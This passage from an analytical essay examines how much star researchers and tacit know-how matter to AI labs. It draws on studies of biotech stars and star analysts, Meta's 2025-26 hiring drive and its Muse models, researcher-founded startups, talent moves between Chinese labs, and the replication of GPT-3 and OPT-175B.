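Biotechnology offers a better estimate of how long such knowledge stays scarce, because the industry grew from a discovery with a clear date, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer's 1973 work on recombining DNA. Lynne Zucker, Michael Darby and Marilynn Brewer identified 327 star scientists who by 1990 had reported more than 40 genetic sequences or written at least 20 articles reporting them. The group found that where and when the stars were publishing largely determined where and when American firms entered the industry, as Zucker and Darby (1998) summarize in *Entrepreneurs, Star Scientists, and Biotechnology*.

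Working with stars mattered much more to biotech firms than being close enough to pick up knowledge from seminars and conversations in bars. Californian firms near universities with productive stars had more products in development, but the whole of that advantage belonged to firms that had published papers with the stars, which usually meant working with them in the laboratory. Of the ten new American biotech firms with the highest market value, nine had published such papers by 1985. The benefit to firms was about as large in Japan, where companies sent employees to work in the stars' university laboratories. Some of the difference probably reflects the stars' choice of partners, since they may have preferred firms that were going to do well anyway.

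Zucker and Darby argue that only particular people have new knowledge of this kind at first, and that others have to learn it by working with them, directly or indirectly. Eventually any reputable graduate programme teaches it, and it then pays no more than the normal return on the cost of learning it. They also found that scientists with a valuable discovery in prospect were more likely to work only with people from their own organisation, which slowed the spread. Zucker and Darby (1996), in *Star scientists and institutional transformation*, estimate that the stars' knowledge had extraordinary value for some 10 to 15 years after 1973. On this account, even a very able star stops earning a premium from a technique once enough other people have learned it.

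### Whether stars can take their performance with them

*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) studied 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996. When a bank hired a star, the star's performance plunged, the team around the star worked less well, and the bank's market value fell. The stars also tended not to stay long. Their performance fell even though analysts who change banks often cover the same companies for the same clients.

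*Can They Take It With Them?*, a later paper by Boris Groysberg with Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda, shows that the decline depended on the kind of move. For all moves taken together, it lasted at least five years. It was worst for analysts who went to a weaker firm or moved alone. For those who moved between firms of equal quality, it lasted two years. Analysts who went to a stronger firm or took colleagues with them showed no significant decline.

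That pattern suggests that a good part of a star's performance came from the firm and the team. It isn't proof, because analysts chose whether to move and the stronger firms chose whom to hire, so the analysts who moved up may already have been improving. Performance was also measured by outside rankings, which can fall because fewer people notice an analyst's work.

Harvard Business Review's *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004) reports that top researchers and software developers also faded after a move, but its detailed figures are for analysts. The Economist's *Are superstars as good when they move jobs?* describes several later studies. Among British corporate-law firms from 2000 to 2017, practice areas that hired a star did worse over the following year than those that did not. Another study, of securities analysts, found that a star's arrival lowered the performance of the existing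 team, especially its lower-ranked members. A study of American biotech firms found that a star who is a good colleague can instead improve the team's performance.

In American football, wide receivers, who depend on complicated plans that they carry out with teammates, did worse after changing teams than those who stayed. Punters, who kick the ball and hardly need anyone else, saw no such drop. An AI researcher who works in a huge shared codebase with dozens of colleagues is probably more like a wide receiver, though someone whose main contribution is a new idea might lose less by moving.

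### What carries over to AI

Collins could tell at once whether a TEA laser worked, because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. When he turned to early gravitational-wave detectors, he had no such test, since physicists were still arguing over what a working detector should detect. AI is much more like the laser case. A team that copies a published method can run the same benchmark as the original developer, see how far short it falls and try again. Missing know-how still slows the team down, but it at least knows that something is missing. This check is weakest during a long training run, where a fault can stay hidden, as one did with GPT-4.5.

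Code also records more of the know-how than a circuit diagram does. The diagram could omit the length of a wire, but a program must specify a value for every setting, including those its author never thought about. Anyone who copies working code copies these values too. Codified knowledge should therefore help others more in AI than it did with lasers, as long as someone publishes it. But leading labs keep most of their training code and data private. An open-weight model released without its recipe is a little like a laser in a sealed box, which others can use and measure without learning how to build one.

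Practice looks harder to get in AI than in laser-building. A TEA laser cost £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that any laser laboratory would already have had, and an experienced builder could put together the simple version in a few days, so the British laboratories could fail repeatedly. An AI lab can practise cheaply on small models, and much of that skill presumably carries over, but each full-scale attempt ties up thousands of chips. Reading about such a run is a poor substitute for having been through one, and this is the strongest reason in these studies for paying more for someone who has already led one.

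Equipment costs also limit how far the studies of stars apply to AI. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to sciences in which equipment is so expensive that a handful of teams do all the work. Frontier AI is such a field. Outsiders could enter a biology subfield with an ordinary laboratory and a grant, but an outsider with a good idea about pretraining may never get the compute to test it at scale. Waldinger's comparison of people and buildings is no more reliable a guide to AI, because a scientist in the 1940s could do some work in a damaged building, whereas an AI lab that lost its chips could train nothing. His finding that good scientists follow stars seems more likely to hold in AI, and it fits Amodei's argument about talent density.

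Knowledge also spreads faster in AI. The biotech stars' techniques took 10 to 15 years to become common knowledge, while Chinese AI labs lag by about seven months on average. Even if distillation explains some of that speed, a researcher's knowledge of a rival's current methods probably loses most of its value within a year or two. A large pay package that runs longer than that makes sense only if the researcher keeps making discoveries in the new job.

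The Economist thinks hiring superstars may make more sense in AI than elsewhere, because a few people can have a disproportionate effect and there are fewer existing staff to upset. But the analysts' record suggests this may work less well for a lab that has fallen behind. Analysts kept up their performance when they moved to stronger firms, whereas stars hired by such a lab would be moving to a weaker one. The lab may be able to make up for that with more compute or by hiring whole teams.

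## Researchers who changed employers: Meta, new companies and Chinese labs

In 2025 Meta already had far more chips than most rivals, and after a failed release it set out to hire groups of researchers from the leading labs as well. This is about as close as the industry has come to an experiment on what top researchers add to a company that has compute but weak models. It also tests the view that other companies can catch up, because researchers who change jobs take with them much of what their old employer learned.

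### Meta's new lab

Critics panned Meta's Llama 4 models when they came out in April 2025, and some accused the company of manipulating the test results. A Meta executive said it was "simply not true" that the company had trained the models on test questions, according to Fortune (2026). The two versions scored 18 and 13 at release on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score like Epoch AI's, according to *Muse Spark* (2026), a note from Artificial Analysis, the testing company that compiles the index.

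Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a supplier of training data, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, as Meta's first chief AI officer. The shares carry no votes, so the deal gave Meta no control of Scale. Much of the price was presumably for Wang, who had built a data business but had no record of leading frontier training runs. His job was to recruit people who had led them and to head the new group they would join, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

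By August 2025 Meta had hired at least 18 researchers from OpenAI and a number from Google, according to *Meet TBD Lab, Meta's Superintelligence SWAT Team*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. The same report puts some offers at hundreds of millions of dollars, and at least two at $1 billion over several years.

*AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮, 2026), a commentary on AI pay, describes a dispute over Meta's offers. News reports in July 2025 mentioned signing bonuses of up to $100 million. Sam Altman of OpenAI said publicly that Meta was making big offers, and Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed them and called them cheap for the value such people create. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay.

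These accounts may all be true if the packages reached $100 million only over several years. With a signing bonus, Meta would be paying for what a researcher already knows, including about a rival. Pay spread over four years depends on the researcher staying, so it is more of a bet on future work.

Some of the talent was already at Meta. Nine members of one of its infrastructure teams moved into the new lab after some of them received offers from Thinking Machines, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. Meta said it had planned the transfer anyway. Either way, a company founded by famous researchers had tried to hire people who were little known outside Meta and who presumably had the same skills when Llama 4 failed.

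### Who stayed

Meta found it harder to keep researchers than to hire them. Several of its prized recruits soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. In the year to August 2026, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785, according to figures that 宁明亮's commentary cites from People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles.

That figure is weaker evidence about stars than it seems. People in AI puts Meta's attrition at about 19% a year, which implies a pool of roughly 4,100 scientists, of whom at most a few dozen were stars. Meta also forced many of the departures. It cut more than 600 jobs in its AI division in October 2025, according to *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025). In May 2026 it told about 8,000 employees across the company that they would be laid off, and it moved about 7,000 others into AI roles, according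 to Observer's *Alexandr Wang Defends Meta's Muse Spark as an 'Appetizer'* (2026). LinkedIn profiles don't show who resigned and who was laid off.

### How Meta's models ranked

The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta had spent the previous nine months rebuilding its pretraining software, with changes to model design, optimisation and data selection, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta kept the model's parameters private, unlike Llama's.

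Muse Spark scored 52 on the Intelligence Index, and only three models scored higher. It was weaker at long practical work, scoring 1,427 on a test of professional tasks, against 1,676 for GPT-5.4 and 1,648 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not Anthropic's best model at the time. Meta described Muse Spark as "small and fast by design", according to iTnews' *Meta unveils first AI model from superintelligence team*. Alexandr Wang conceded in June that it was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models".

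Meta followed it with Muse Spark 1.1 in July, Muse Spark 1.2 in August, and Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full in October. The table shows where Meta's best model stood on the index in April, August and October.

| Date | Meta's best model | Score | Models ahead of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | 52 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | 54 | Claude Opus 5 (61), Claude Fable 5 (60), GPT-5.6 Sol (59), Kimi K3 (57), GPT-5.5 (55) |
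| October 2026 | Muse Wonder Full | 56 | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) |

The August scores come from OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2* and the October ones from Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*. Scores in different rows aren't comparable, because Artificial Analysis revises its index. Muse Spark's score of 52 in April had become 43 by August, so comparing the April and August rows makes Meta's 11-point gain look like two points.

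In October, Meta ranked second in its launch comparison with rivals and led on some tests of legal and financial work. Alexandr Wang called the new models "true frontier models" in an interview for Griffin's (2026) *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place on the index with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Unless the index changed again in between, Meta was nine points behind within about a month.

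### What changed Meta's results

Llama 4 is good evidence that compute alone isn't enough. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was $72.2 billion. Much of that was for advertising and other products, but a shortage of chips probably doesn't explain Llama 4's score of 18. Ten months after Alexandr Wang arrived, Meta ranked fourth.

Not all of that jump came from the new people. Artificial Analysis tested the Llama 4 models as non-reasoning models, while Muse Spark is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first such model in September 2024, and several companies had followed by the time Meta's lab existed. Any competent team would have gained a lot by adopting the method. Meta also changed its leadership, structure and training software in the same months, and it is impossible to say what each contributed.

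Muse Spark was small, so its improvement over Llama 4 probably came more from better methods than from the size of the final training run. Recruits who had used such methods at OpenAI and Google were an obvious source. Muse Wonder is bigger, and Meta trained it in a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, so compute probably explains more of its gain over the Muse Spark models. In June Alexandr Wang said that money was not the barrier to reaching the frontier, and that the task was to keep scaling data, compute and research. Meta expects to raise its capital spending to between $125 billion and $145 billion in 2026, so it is evidently not relying on its recruits alone.

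The recruits also showed no visible decline like the one Groysberg found in star analysts who moved to weaker firms. That fits his exception for people who take colleagues with them, since a researcher who joined Meta from OpenAI had at least 17 former OpenAI colleagues there.

In the August row, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored three points more than Meta's best model, which supports the catch-up view because Moonshot had far less money and no comparable hiring campaign. Distillation may explain some of Kimi K3's result, but Meta's hiring still looks like an expensive way to catch up with the frontier, and other companies have found cheaper ones. Meta had not led on general capability by December 2026.

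### Companies founded by departing researchers

Star researchers who leave to start a company have the talent but must find the compute, the reverse of Meta's problem. Four well-known companies began this way.

| Company | Founding team | Money | Compute | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | Seven people from OpenAI, led by Dario Amodei | $81 billion from its 2026 share sale alone | $18.8 billion spent in the first nine months of 2026, by Sacra's estimate | First on the index in November 2026, with 65 |
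| xAI (2023), now part of SpaceX | Elon Musk and 11 researchers from Google, OpenAI and elsewhere | About $12 billion raised in 2024 | Its own data centre, with 100,000 chips by late 2024 | Joint third among US companies in August 2026, with 54 |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, and two others | About $3 billion by spring 2025 | No public total | No public model to rank |
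| Thinking Machines (2025) | Mira Murati and others, mostly from OpenAI | About $2 billion in its first funding round | No public total | Inkling, with 25 |

Anthropic is the best example for the talent view. Several of its founders had worked on GPT-3 together at OpenAI, and all seven founders were still at the company in 2025. But Anthropic didn't have a model that rivaled OpenAI's best until it released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, three years after it started, and by then investors had put billions of dollars into the company.

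xAI bought compute sooner and got close to the frontier faster. Its Grok 4 was among the strongest models in the world in July 2025, two years after the company announced itself. By August 2026 the newer Grok 4.5 was seven points behind the leader. So a good team with an enormous supply of chips and a rich founder could reach the leading group in two years, but it didn't stay at the top.

Thinking Machines had a founding team as experienced as either of theirs. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer (High) vs. Inkling (Xhigh)* gives the company's Inkling model 25 on the index, far from the frontier. The most likely reason is a lack of compute. The company's entire first funding round would have paid for about one month of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, at the rate Sacra estimates for 2026. Thinking Machines is also under two years old and doesn't seem to be aiming for the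 largest possible model. Its Inkling 2 Mini, from November 2026, scored 20, but Artificial Analysis places it among the best models for the number of parameters it uses at a time, which is roughly what one would expect of very good researchers with few chips.

Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July 2026, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year. She cited the toll on her health and wanted a more focused job, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI within days. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. The company had said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so outsiders can't judge whether Sutskever's reputation was worth what investors paid for it.

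Departures don't settle the matter, though, since xAI lost founders too. One of them, Ross Nordeen, joined Anthropic in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), which is not a very careful article. People in AI estimates that Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in the year to August 2026, and that the median researcher had been there for less than ten months. If those figures are roughly right, most of the people who work on Anthropic's leading models learned their trade elsewhere. Amodei's argument for talent density depends on trust between colleagues, and most of them have had little time to build it. According to Axios, Amodei has expressed concern that new people are joining for the money rather than the mission.

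Comparing four famous companies also makes founders look more successful than they are, because it leaves out companies that gave up. 宁明亮's commentary describes several. Microsoft paid Inflection a $620 million licence fee, plus $30 million for a promise not to sue, and hired nearly its whole team. Amazon paid about $330 million to license Adept's technology and hired its founders. Google paid $2.7 billion for a licence from Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, and the company's two founders returned to Google. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy protection in October 2026.

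The buyer in each of these deals was one of the largest owners of data centres. Some founders no doubt wanted the money, but Axios reports that top researchers also care a great deal about access to compute and a say in what a lab builds. Top researchers therefore tend to move to companies with more compute, which makes it hard to tell whether a good model is due to the researchers or the compute.

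Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI and one of the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, left Google for the second time in the summer of 2026 to join OpenAI. Google had paid $2.7 billion for a deal that brought him back, along with other staff and a licence, and it got about two years of his work. The deal may still have been a good one if that work was valuable enough and if what he taught colleagues stayed at Google.

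### How a recipe travels between Chinese labs

Chinese labs have hired each other's researchers for years, largely to learn each other's recipes. A new hire's knowledge of which experiments failed probably saves the employer more money than any single trick.

According to Wallstreetcn, Zhou Chang led pretraining at Alibaba for multimodal models, which handle images and video as well as text. In the second half of 2024, Zhou moved to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, for a package of at least 10 million yuan a year. Wallstreetcn credits Zhou with a rapid breakthrough in ByteDance's multimodal work, which became the basis of its popular video generator, Seedance.

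The second example is Cheng Ye'an, a core contributor to the GLM-4.5 models at Zhipu, the company now called Z.ai. Cheng moved to Moonshot in 2026, and the Kimi K3 technical report lists Cheng as an author. Zhipu's strength was agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software over many steps without help. According to an industry insider, Cheng's main contribution was to post-training for this kind of coding.

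Neither story proves that the hire made the difference. Alibaba had Zhou and the same know-how first, so it could have made the hit video model if that know-how had been enough. ByteDance presumably added things that Zhou couldn't bring, including an enormous stock of short videos and the chips to train on them. In Cheng's case, the methods were already partly public, since Zhipu had released GLM-4.5 as an open-weight model with a technical report. Moonshot could have read about many of them without hiring anybody. Cheng would still have known what the report left out, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much that was. Both stories also come from one article, and companies and headhunters remember the hires that worked out.

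A third case concerns leadership more than secrets. ByteDance's model team, Seed, was first led by Zhu Wenjia, a senior engineer with experience in search, advertising and recommendation. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, then spent eight months persuading Wu Yonghui to join. Wu was a research vice-president at Google DeepMind who had worked closely on Gemini. Insiders concluded that a large training effort needs a leader who has done the job before. This is the strongest Chinese example of why tacit knowledge matters, because ByteDance already had money, chips and thousands of engineers. It also shows one way American know-how reaches China.

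Tencent has gone furthest in trying to acquire a whole team's experience. Nearly 70 specialists left Seed over the past year and about 30 of them joined Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). They included the head of Seed's visual AI platform, an infrastructure specialist and Feng Jiashi, who now leads a multimodal team at Tencent. Groysberg's findings suggest that a group like this should keep more of its performance than 30 people who move separately. Tencent also put researchers it hired from the United States, such as Yao Shunyu, in charge of whole teams. But a reorganisation in July 2026 led to departures, and one chief research scientist resigned less than nine months after joining. Tencent had no model near the top of the August ranking.

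Moonshot and DeepSeek have lost far fewer people than the large companies, according to a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews. They are also among the most successful Chinese developers. In August, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models that scored higher than Moonshot's Kimi K3. Stability might contribute to this success, because a team that stays together retains its knowledge of failed experiments. It could just as well be a result, because people rarely leave a successful company whose shares are rising. Still, the low turnover counts against the idea that a Chinese lab must constantly hire researchers for their knowledge of other labs' methods to keep up.

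The 36Kr article compares researchers who change labs to chefs who change restaurants. No restaurant stays ahead for long, but the food gets better everywhere. That seems a fair description of competition between Chinese labs, but it is no reason to expect them to pass the American leaders, since hiring another lab's researchers only brings in methods that already exist.

Hiring also spreads know-how in the United States, and companies have begun to fight it in court. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, according to Axios. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information from job candidates.

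### Two studies of ordinary job moves

The cases so far involve a few hundred people at most. Two studies use databases of online professional profiles to follow AI workers more broadly, most of whom have never worked on a frontier model.

Wang and colleagues began with 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023. They classed people as AI workers if their job title or description contained terms such as "machine learning" or "neural network", and traced their moves between employers. Of 3,502 listed American companies, 2,189 had hired AI workers from other firms, and those workers came from 15,964 employers.

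For each company they then calculated a figure they call the AI pool:

AI pool = Σ aᵢpᵢ

Here aᵢ is the share of former employer i's staff who are AI workers, and pᵢ is the share of the company's AI recruits who came from there. A company that took half its AI recruits from a firm with 10% AI staff and half from a firm with 2% would have a pool of 6%. The question was whether companies with a higher pool sold more than others in the same industry with the same capital, materials and labour.

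Doubling the pool goes with only about 0.35% more sales, a coefficient of 0.005. Earlier research had put the equivalent coefficient for IT workers in general at 0.02 to 0.03. Wang and colleagues reach their main finding, that AI spillovers are two to three times those of other IT, only after dividing each effect by the group's share of the workforce, which is about 0.2% for AI workers and 2% for IT workers. On those rounded figures, the result is 2.5 for AI and 1 to 1.5 for IT, so the ratio is closer to two than to three.

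The claim is therefore about the effect per worker, and even that is uncertain. When Wang and colleagues added recruits from other IT jobs to the calculation, the AI coefficient fell to 0.002, against 0.005 for the other IT workers. Their method also compares companies within an industry, so the same pattern would appear if well-run companies both sold more and attracted better recruits. They tried to address this by using differences between states in how strictly courts enforce non-compete agreements, which limit workers' freedom to join a rival. The effect was slightly larger with this method. That is reassuring, but the states with the loosest rules include California, and companies that recruit there may differ in other ways. The result also held when they left out companies based in California.

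After accounting for the structure of the former employers, Wang and colleagues found that the AI pool by itself was no longer linked to higher sales. Higher sales were instead linked to recruiting from firms that the study classes as flat, meaning they have few layers of management for their size. Wang and colleagues think that people in such firms do a wider range of work and learn how to fit AI to a business.

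The measure of flatness is weak, however. It is the number of employees divided by the number of levels found in job titles, with a maximum of 12 levels. A company with 100,000 employees and all 12 levels scores about 8,300, while a start-up with 100 employees and four levels scores 25 and so counts as more hierarchical. The result may partly reflect the benefit of hiring people from very large companies.

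Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, used 535 million job records to map moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. AI hiring became more concentrated over that period, with the 10% of companies that recruited most taking 55.8% of the AI workers who moved in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. The equivalent share for other kinds of hiring stayed at around 83%, so the increase partly moved AI hiring closer to the normal pattern.

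They also estimated how much past hiring attracts more hiring. In the United States, a company that had hired twice as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other workers. In Southeast Asia, the figure for AI workers was about 2.36. Talent seems to attract talent, which fits Waldinger's finding on German scientists, but the extra pull in the United States is small.

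Leading recruiters were much more likely to lose their position in AI than in other fields. Li and colleagues define each region's core as the top tenth of companies by a score that gives more weight to recruits hired from other strong recruiters. On average, 72.6% of the American core for AI hiring kept its place from one year to the next, compared with 90.5% for hiring outside AI. If those rates held and no company returned after dropping out, about a fifth of the AI core would remain after five years, compared with about three-fifths of the non-AI core.

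Chance explains some of this turnover. Companies hire far fewer AI workers than other workers, so a few recruits can move a company in or out of the top tenth. The American AI network had 2,255 companies in 2022, so the core contained about 225, and turnover was presumably greatest among those near the cutoff. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple held the top five places.

Li and colleagues found that companies that rose sharply in the network were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that did not, but they found no clear rise in earnings. They accept that good prospects could have attracted both the workers and the investors.

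Both studies mostly cover the years before generative AI, and they count hiring only by listed companies, which excludes OpenAI and Anthropic as recruiters. They are better evidence on second-tier talent than on stars. A typical company gains a little from hiring people who have worked with AI elsewhere, and a company outside the leading group has a fair chance of joining it.

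## Reproducing a known model: GPT-3 in 2022 and small teams since 2025

Attempts to copy GPT-3 are a better test of how far published knowledge can take a company than hiring cases are, because a company that hires a rival's researcher also gets unpublished know-how. OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples, with no special training for them. The paper gave its size, design and training settings, but OpenAI kept the model, the training code and the data private.

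In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier later traced who managed to build models comparable to GPT-3. Cottier studied nine models, including GPT-3, and consulted about 30 experts, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. The estimates are rough, with many ranges spanning a factor of ten.

### How long the copying took

DeepMind finished training Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta published OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replica, 23 months after the paper. Cottier counted a model as a replica only if it had the same design as the original and scored within 2% of it on the same benchmarks. OPT-175B only just qualified, because it scored about 2% worse on average over 14 benchmarks.

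The seven-month figure is the time until DeepMind finished training Gopher, while the 23-month figure is the time until Meta published its model. DeepMind published Gopher a year after training it. Meta finished training in early January 2022, about 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, so DeepMind was a year ahead of Meta in training but only about five months ahead in publishing.

Geoffrey Irving, a senior author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 appeared, and that GPT-3 added "an organizational push". Google, which already had the engineers, data and chips, took about 18 months to train PaLM, a better model than GPT-3. Cottier thinks both labs had lacked the insight that such models were useful and that making them bigger would reliably make them better. This fits Amodei's account of the early scaling experiments.

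Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published nothing, another lab would have reached that insight about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months. That would be a short lead for one of the most valuable ideas in the field, though the estimate is little more than informed intuition.

Meta also spent much less of its 23 months copying GPT-3 than it seems. Cottier estimates that the OPT-175B project took 78 days. Counting back from the end of training, the team started about 17 months into that period, and the paper came out about four months after training ended. Most of the lag was therefore the time Meta took to decide to build its own GPT-3.

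### What stood in the way

Cottier estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million in compute for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B. The estimates rise to about $49 million and $6 million when they include failed runs and preliminary experiments. These totals are mostly the final-run costs multiplied by an assumed factor, so they aren't independent evidence. OpenAI's core team for building and testing its model had 25 people, and Meta's had 11.

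The sevenfold fall in cost came more from Nvidia's newer chips than from Meta's own work. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100 chips, and the A100 chips that Meta used could be up to six times as efficient for this task. Any team that waited two years for the newer chips would have got most of the saving.

Cottier ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle to reproducing GPT-3 and engineering expertise as the second, with raw data and ideas far behind. Collecting a data set like GPT-3's cost perhaps $660,000, and most of the ideas were public. An average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range of 3 to 81. Cottier acknowledges that this comparison can mislead, because a skill can be scarce even if the salaries of the few people who have it are small compared with spending on compute.

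EleutherAI, an independent research collective, provides the best evidence that compute was the main constraint. It tried to replicate GPT-3 with no money of its own. The cloud company CoreWeave gave it chips in order to test them, and two people did most of the work. The resulting model had 20 billion parameters and was clearly worse than GPT-3. Sid Black, who contributed the most, told Cottier that the team had been short of compute rather than talent. Cottier is 85% confident that by 2022 nobody had built a model of GPT-3's class without the involvement of a company that worked on machine learning and had more than $10 million.

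The published details helped less than one might expect. Cottier estimates that knowing all the training settings of a model like GPT-3 saves about 8% of the compute needed to copy it. Knowing them saved EleutherAI about a month. The lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months and Meta by only two weeks, presumably because Meta had more engineers to write its own. Cottier ranks publicity about what GPT-3 could do as the biggest help, followed by donated compute and then open-source training software.

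### How the models spread

Cottier distinguishes four ways a model can spread. In open publication, the developer releases the model. In replication, someone else trains a near-identical one. In incremental research, another lab changes the method a little and gets a comparable or better model. In multiple discovery, two groups reach the same result independently. Cottier left out leaks and espionage, which did not seem to have mattered by then.

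Until May 2022, models like GPT-3 spread almost entirely through incremental research. Cottier counted nine such models that other labs had built this way, and none of the developers had made their model's parameters widely available. That month, Meta gave researchers access to OPT-175B on request. Open publication then became the main way such models spread, because far more people could download a model than could train one.

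Smaller releases had made the larger ones possible. Nvidia published Megatron-LM, its code for splitting one model across many chips, and Meta, EleutherAI, the Israeli start-up AI21 Labs and the BigScience project in France all built on it. Cottier calls this a "diffusion cascade". Each team that publishes a tool, a data set or a smaller model reduces the work for the next, even if the original model stays private.

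In March 2022 DeepMind published evidence that developers had been making their models too big and training them on too little text. Cottier estimates that following this finding cut the compute needed for a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third. At the time, BigScience was already training its own model of 176 billion parameters, using settings from its own experiments and OpenAI's papers. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that BigScience responded by training the model for another 25 billion tokens (fragments of words) on text it had already used.

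### What skill was worth in dollars

Cottier's study estimates how far money could have replaced skill in replicating GPT-3 in May 2022. A team with about $2 million to spend on compute (range $0.5 million to $5 million) would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven labs. With about $10 million (range $3 million to $30 million), four people would have been enough if they had two years of combined experience training models of at least a billion parameters.

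Behind these figures is a short formula:

budget = Q × C × K × D ÷ U

Q is the number of arithmetic operations in the final run, and C is the list price of one operation on a chip running at full speed. For GPT-3, on A100 chips rented from Google, Q × C comes to about $0.8 million. K, D and U depend on the team. K is the project's total compute, including experiments and failures, as a multiple of the final run. D is the fraction of the list price that the team pays for its chips. U is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that the team achieves.

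For a top lab, Cottier assumes K is 2, D is 0.3 because the lab owns its chips, and U is 0.5. That gives a budget of about $1 million. For the four engineers, K is 5, D is 0.63 because they rent chips, and U is 0.3, which gives $8.6 million.

The two budgets differ by a factor of almost nine, but skill explains only part of the gap. If the four engineers paid the top lab's price for chips, they would need $4.1 million. On these assumptions, skill accounts for a factor of about four and cheaper chips for a factor of about two. Cottier combines the two factors because the most skilled teams tend to work at companies that own data centres.

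In this case, a factor of four was worth about $3 million, which is less than many star researchers now earn in a year. The same factor would be worth far more on a frontier lab's budget.

The real teams did better than Cottier's hypothetical engineers. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports a speed per chip that works out at 47% of the A100's theoretical maximum, close to the figure for a top lab. EleutherAI reached about 38% and used only a third of its compute on preliminary work, so its K was about 1.5. Stella Biderman, one of its main contributors, told Cottier that the team had already trained several smaller models and had probably been a bit lucky. So with good open software, small teams could train a model of known design almost as efficiently as the top labs.

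### What the OPT-175B engineers had to know

Meta published the OPT-175B team's logbook, 114 pages of notes by the engineers who kept the training run going. It is an unusually detailed record of the expertise involved in training large models.

The team had five engineers, about 1,000 chips and three months, according to *Has It Trained Yet?* (Teague, 2022), an unofficial account of a talk by Susan Zhang of Meta. Training needed about 33 uninterrupted days, which left two months for design and testing. The team made about ten false starts in the first month. It began with another Meta team's settings, moved towards those published for GPT-3, and often reversed changes after trying them. A bug in the code that split the model across chips wasted some of these early runs.

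Copying a published recipe was not enough. The best settings seemed to differ between the V100 chips used for GPT-3 and Meta's A100s. Tests on smaller models were also a poor guide, because many of the instabilities were hard to reproduce at small scale and a version with 66 billion parameters was less stable than the full-size model.

The most instructive problem was divergence, when the model's prediction error suddenly rises instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped to go back to an earlier saved copy of the model and lower the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters. No paper on GPT-3 would have explained which copy to use. They noticed that when training diverged, a scaling factor that stops very small numbers from vanishing in low-precision arithmetic would fall to zero, and the signals in the model's last layer would grow sharply. So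 they restarted from copies saved while the scaling factor was still at least one and the signals were about to shrink.

They also tried a simpler optimiser, which soon stopped making progress, and lowered the limit on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3. Earlier, they had dropped parts of a public data set that caused sudden jumps in a small model.

Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate another 70 or more automatic restarts. *OPT-175B*, a page of technical notes on the run, estimates that the model was training only 52% to 59% of the time.

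*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes, quotes a warning in the logbook that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. If that was the price of the whole cluster, three months would have cost about $5.4 million, close to Cottier's estimate of $6 million for the project.

The price also explains why the team had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate. According to an abstract for another of Zhang's talks, in Fu (2023), in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*, such experimentation looks "rather haphazard" because there is too little compute time to test every choice. Research taste should matter most in this situation, yet a team of five with no famous members got through it.

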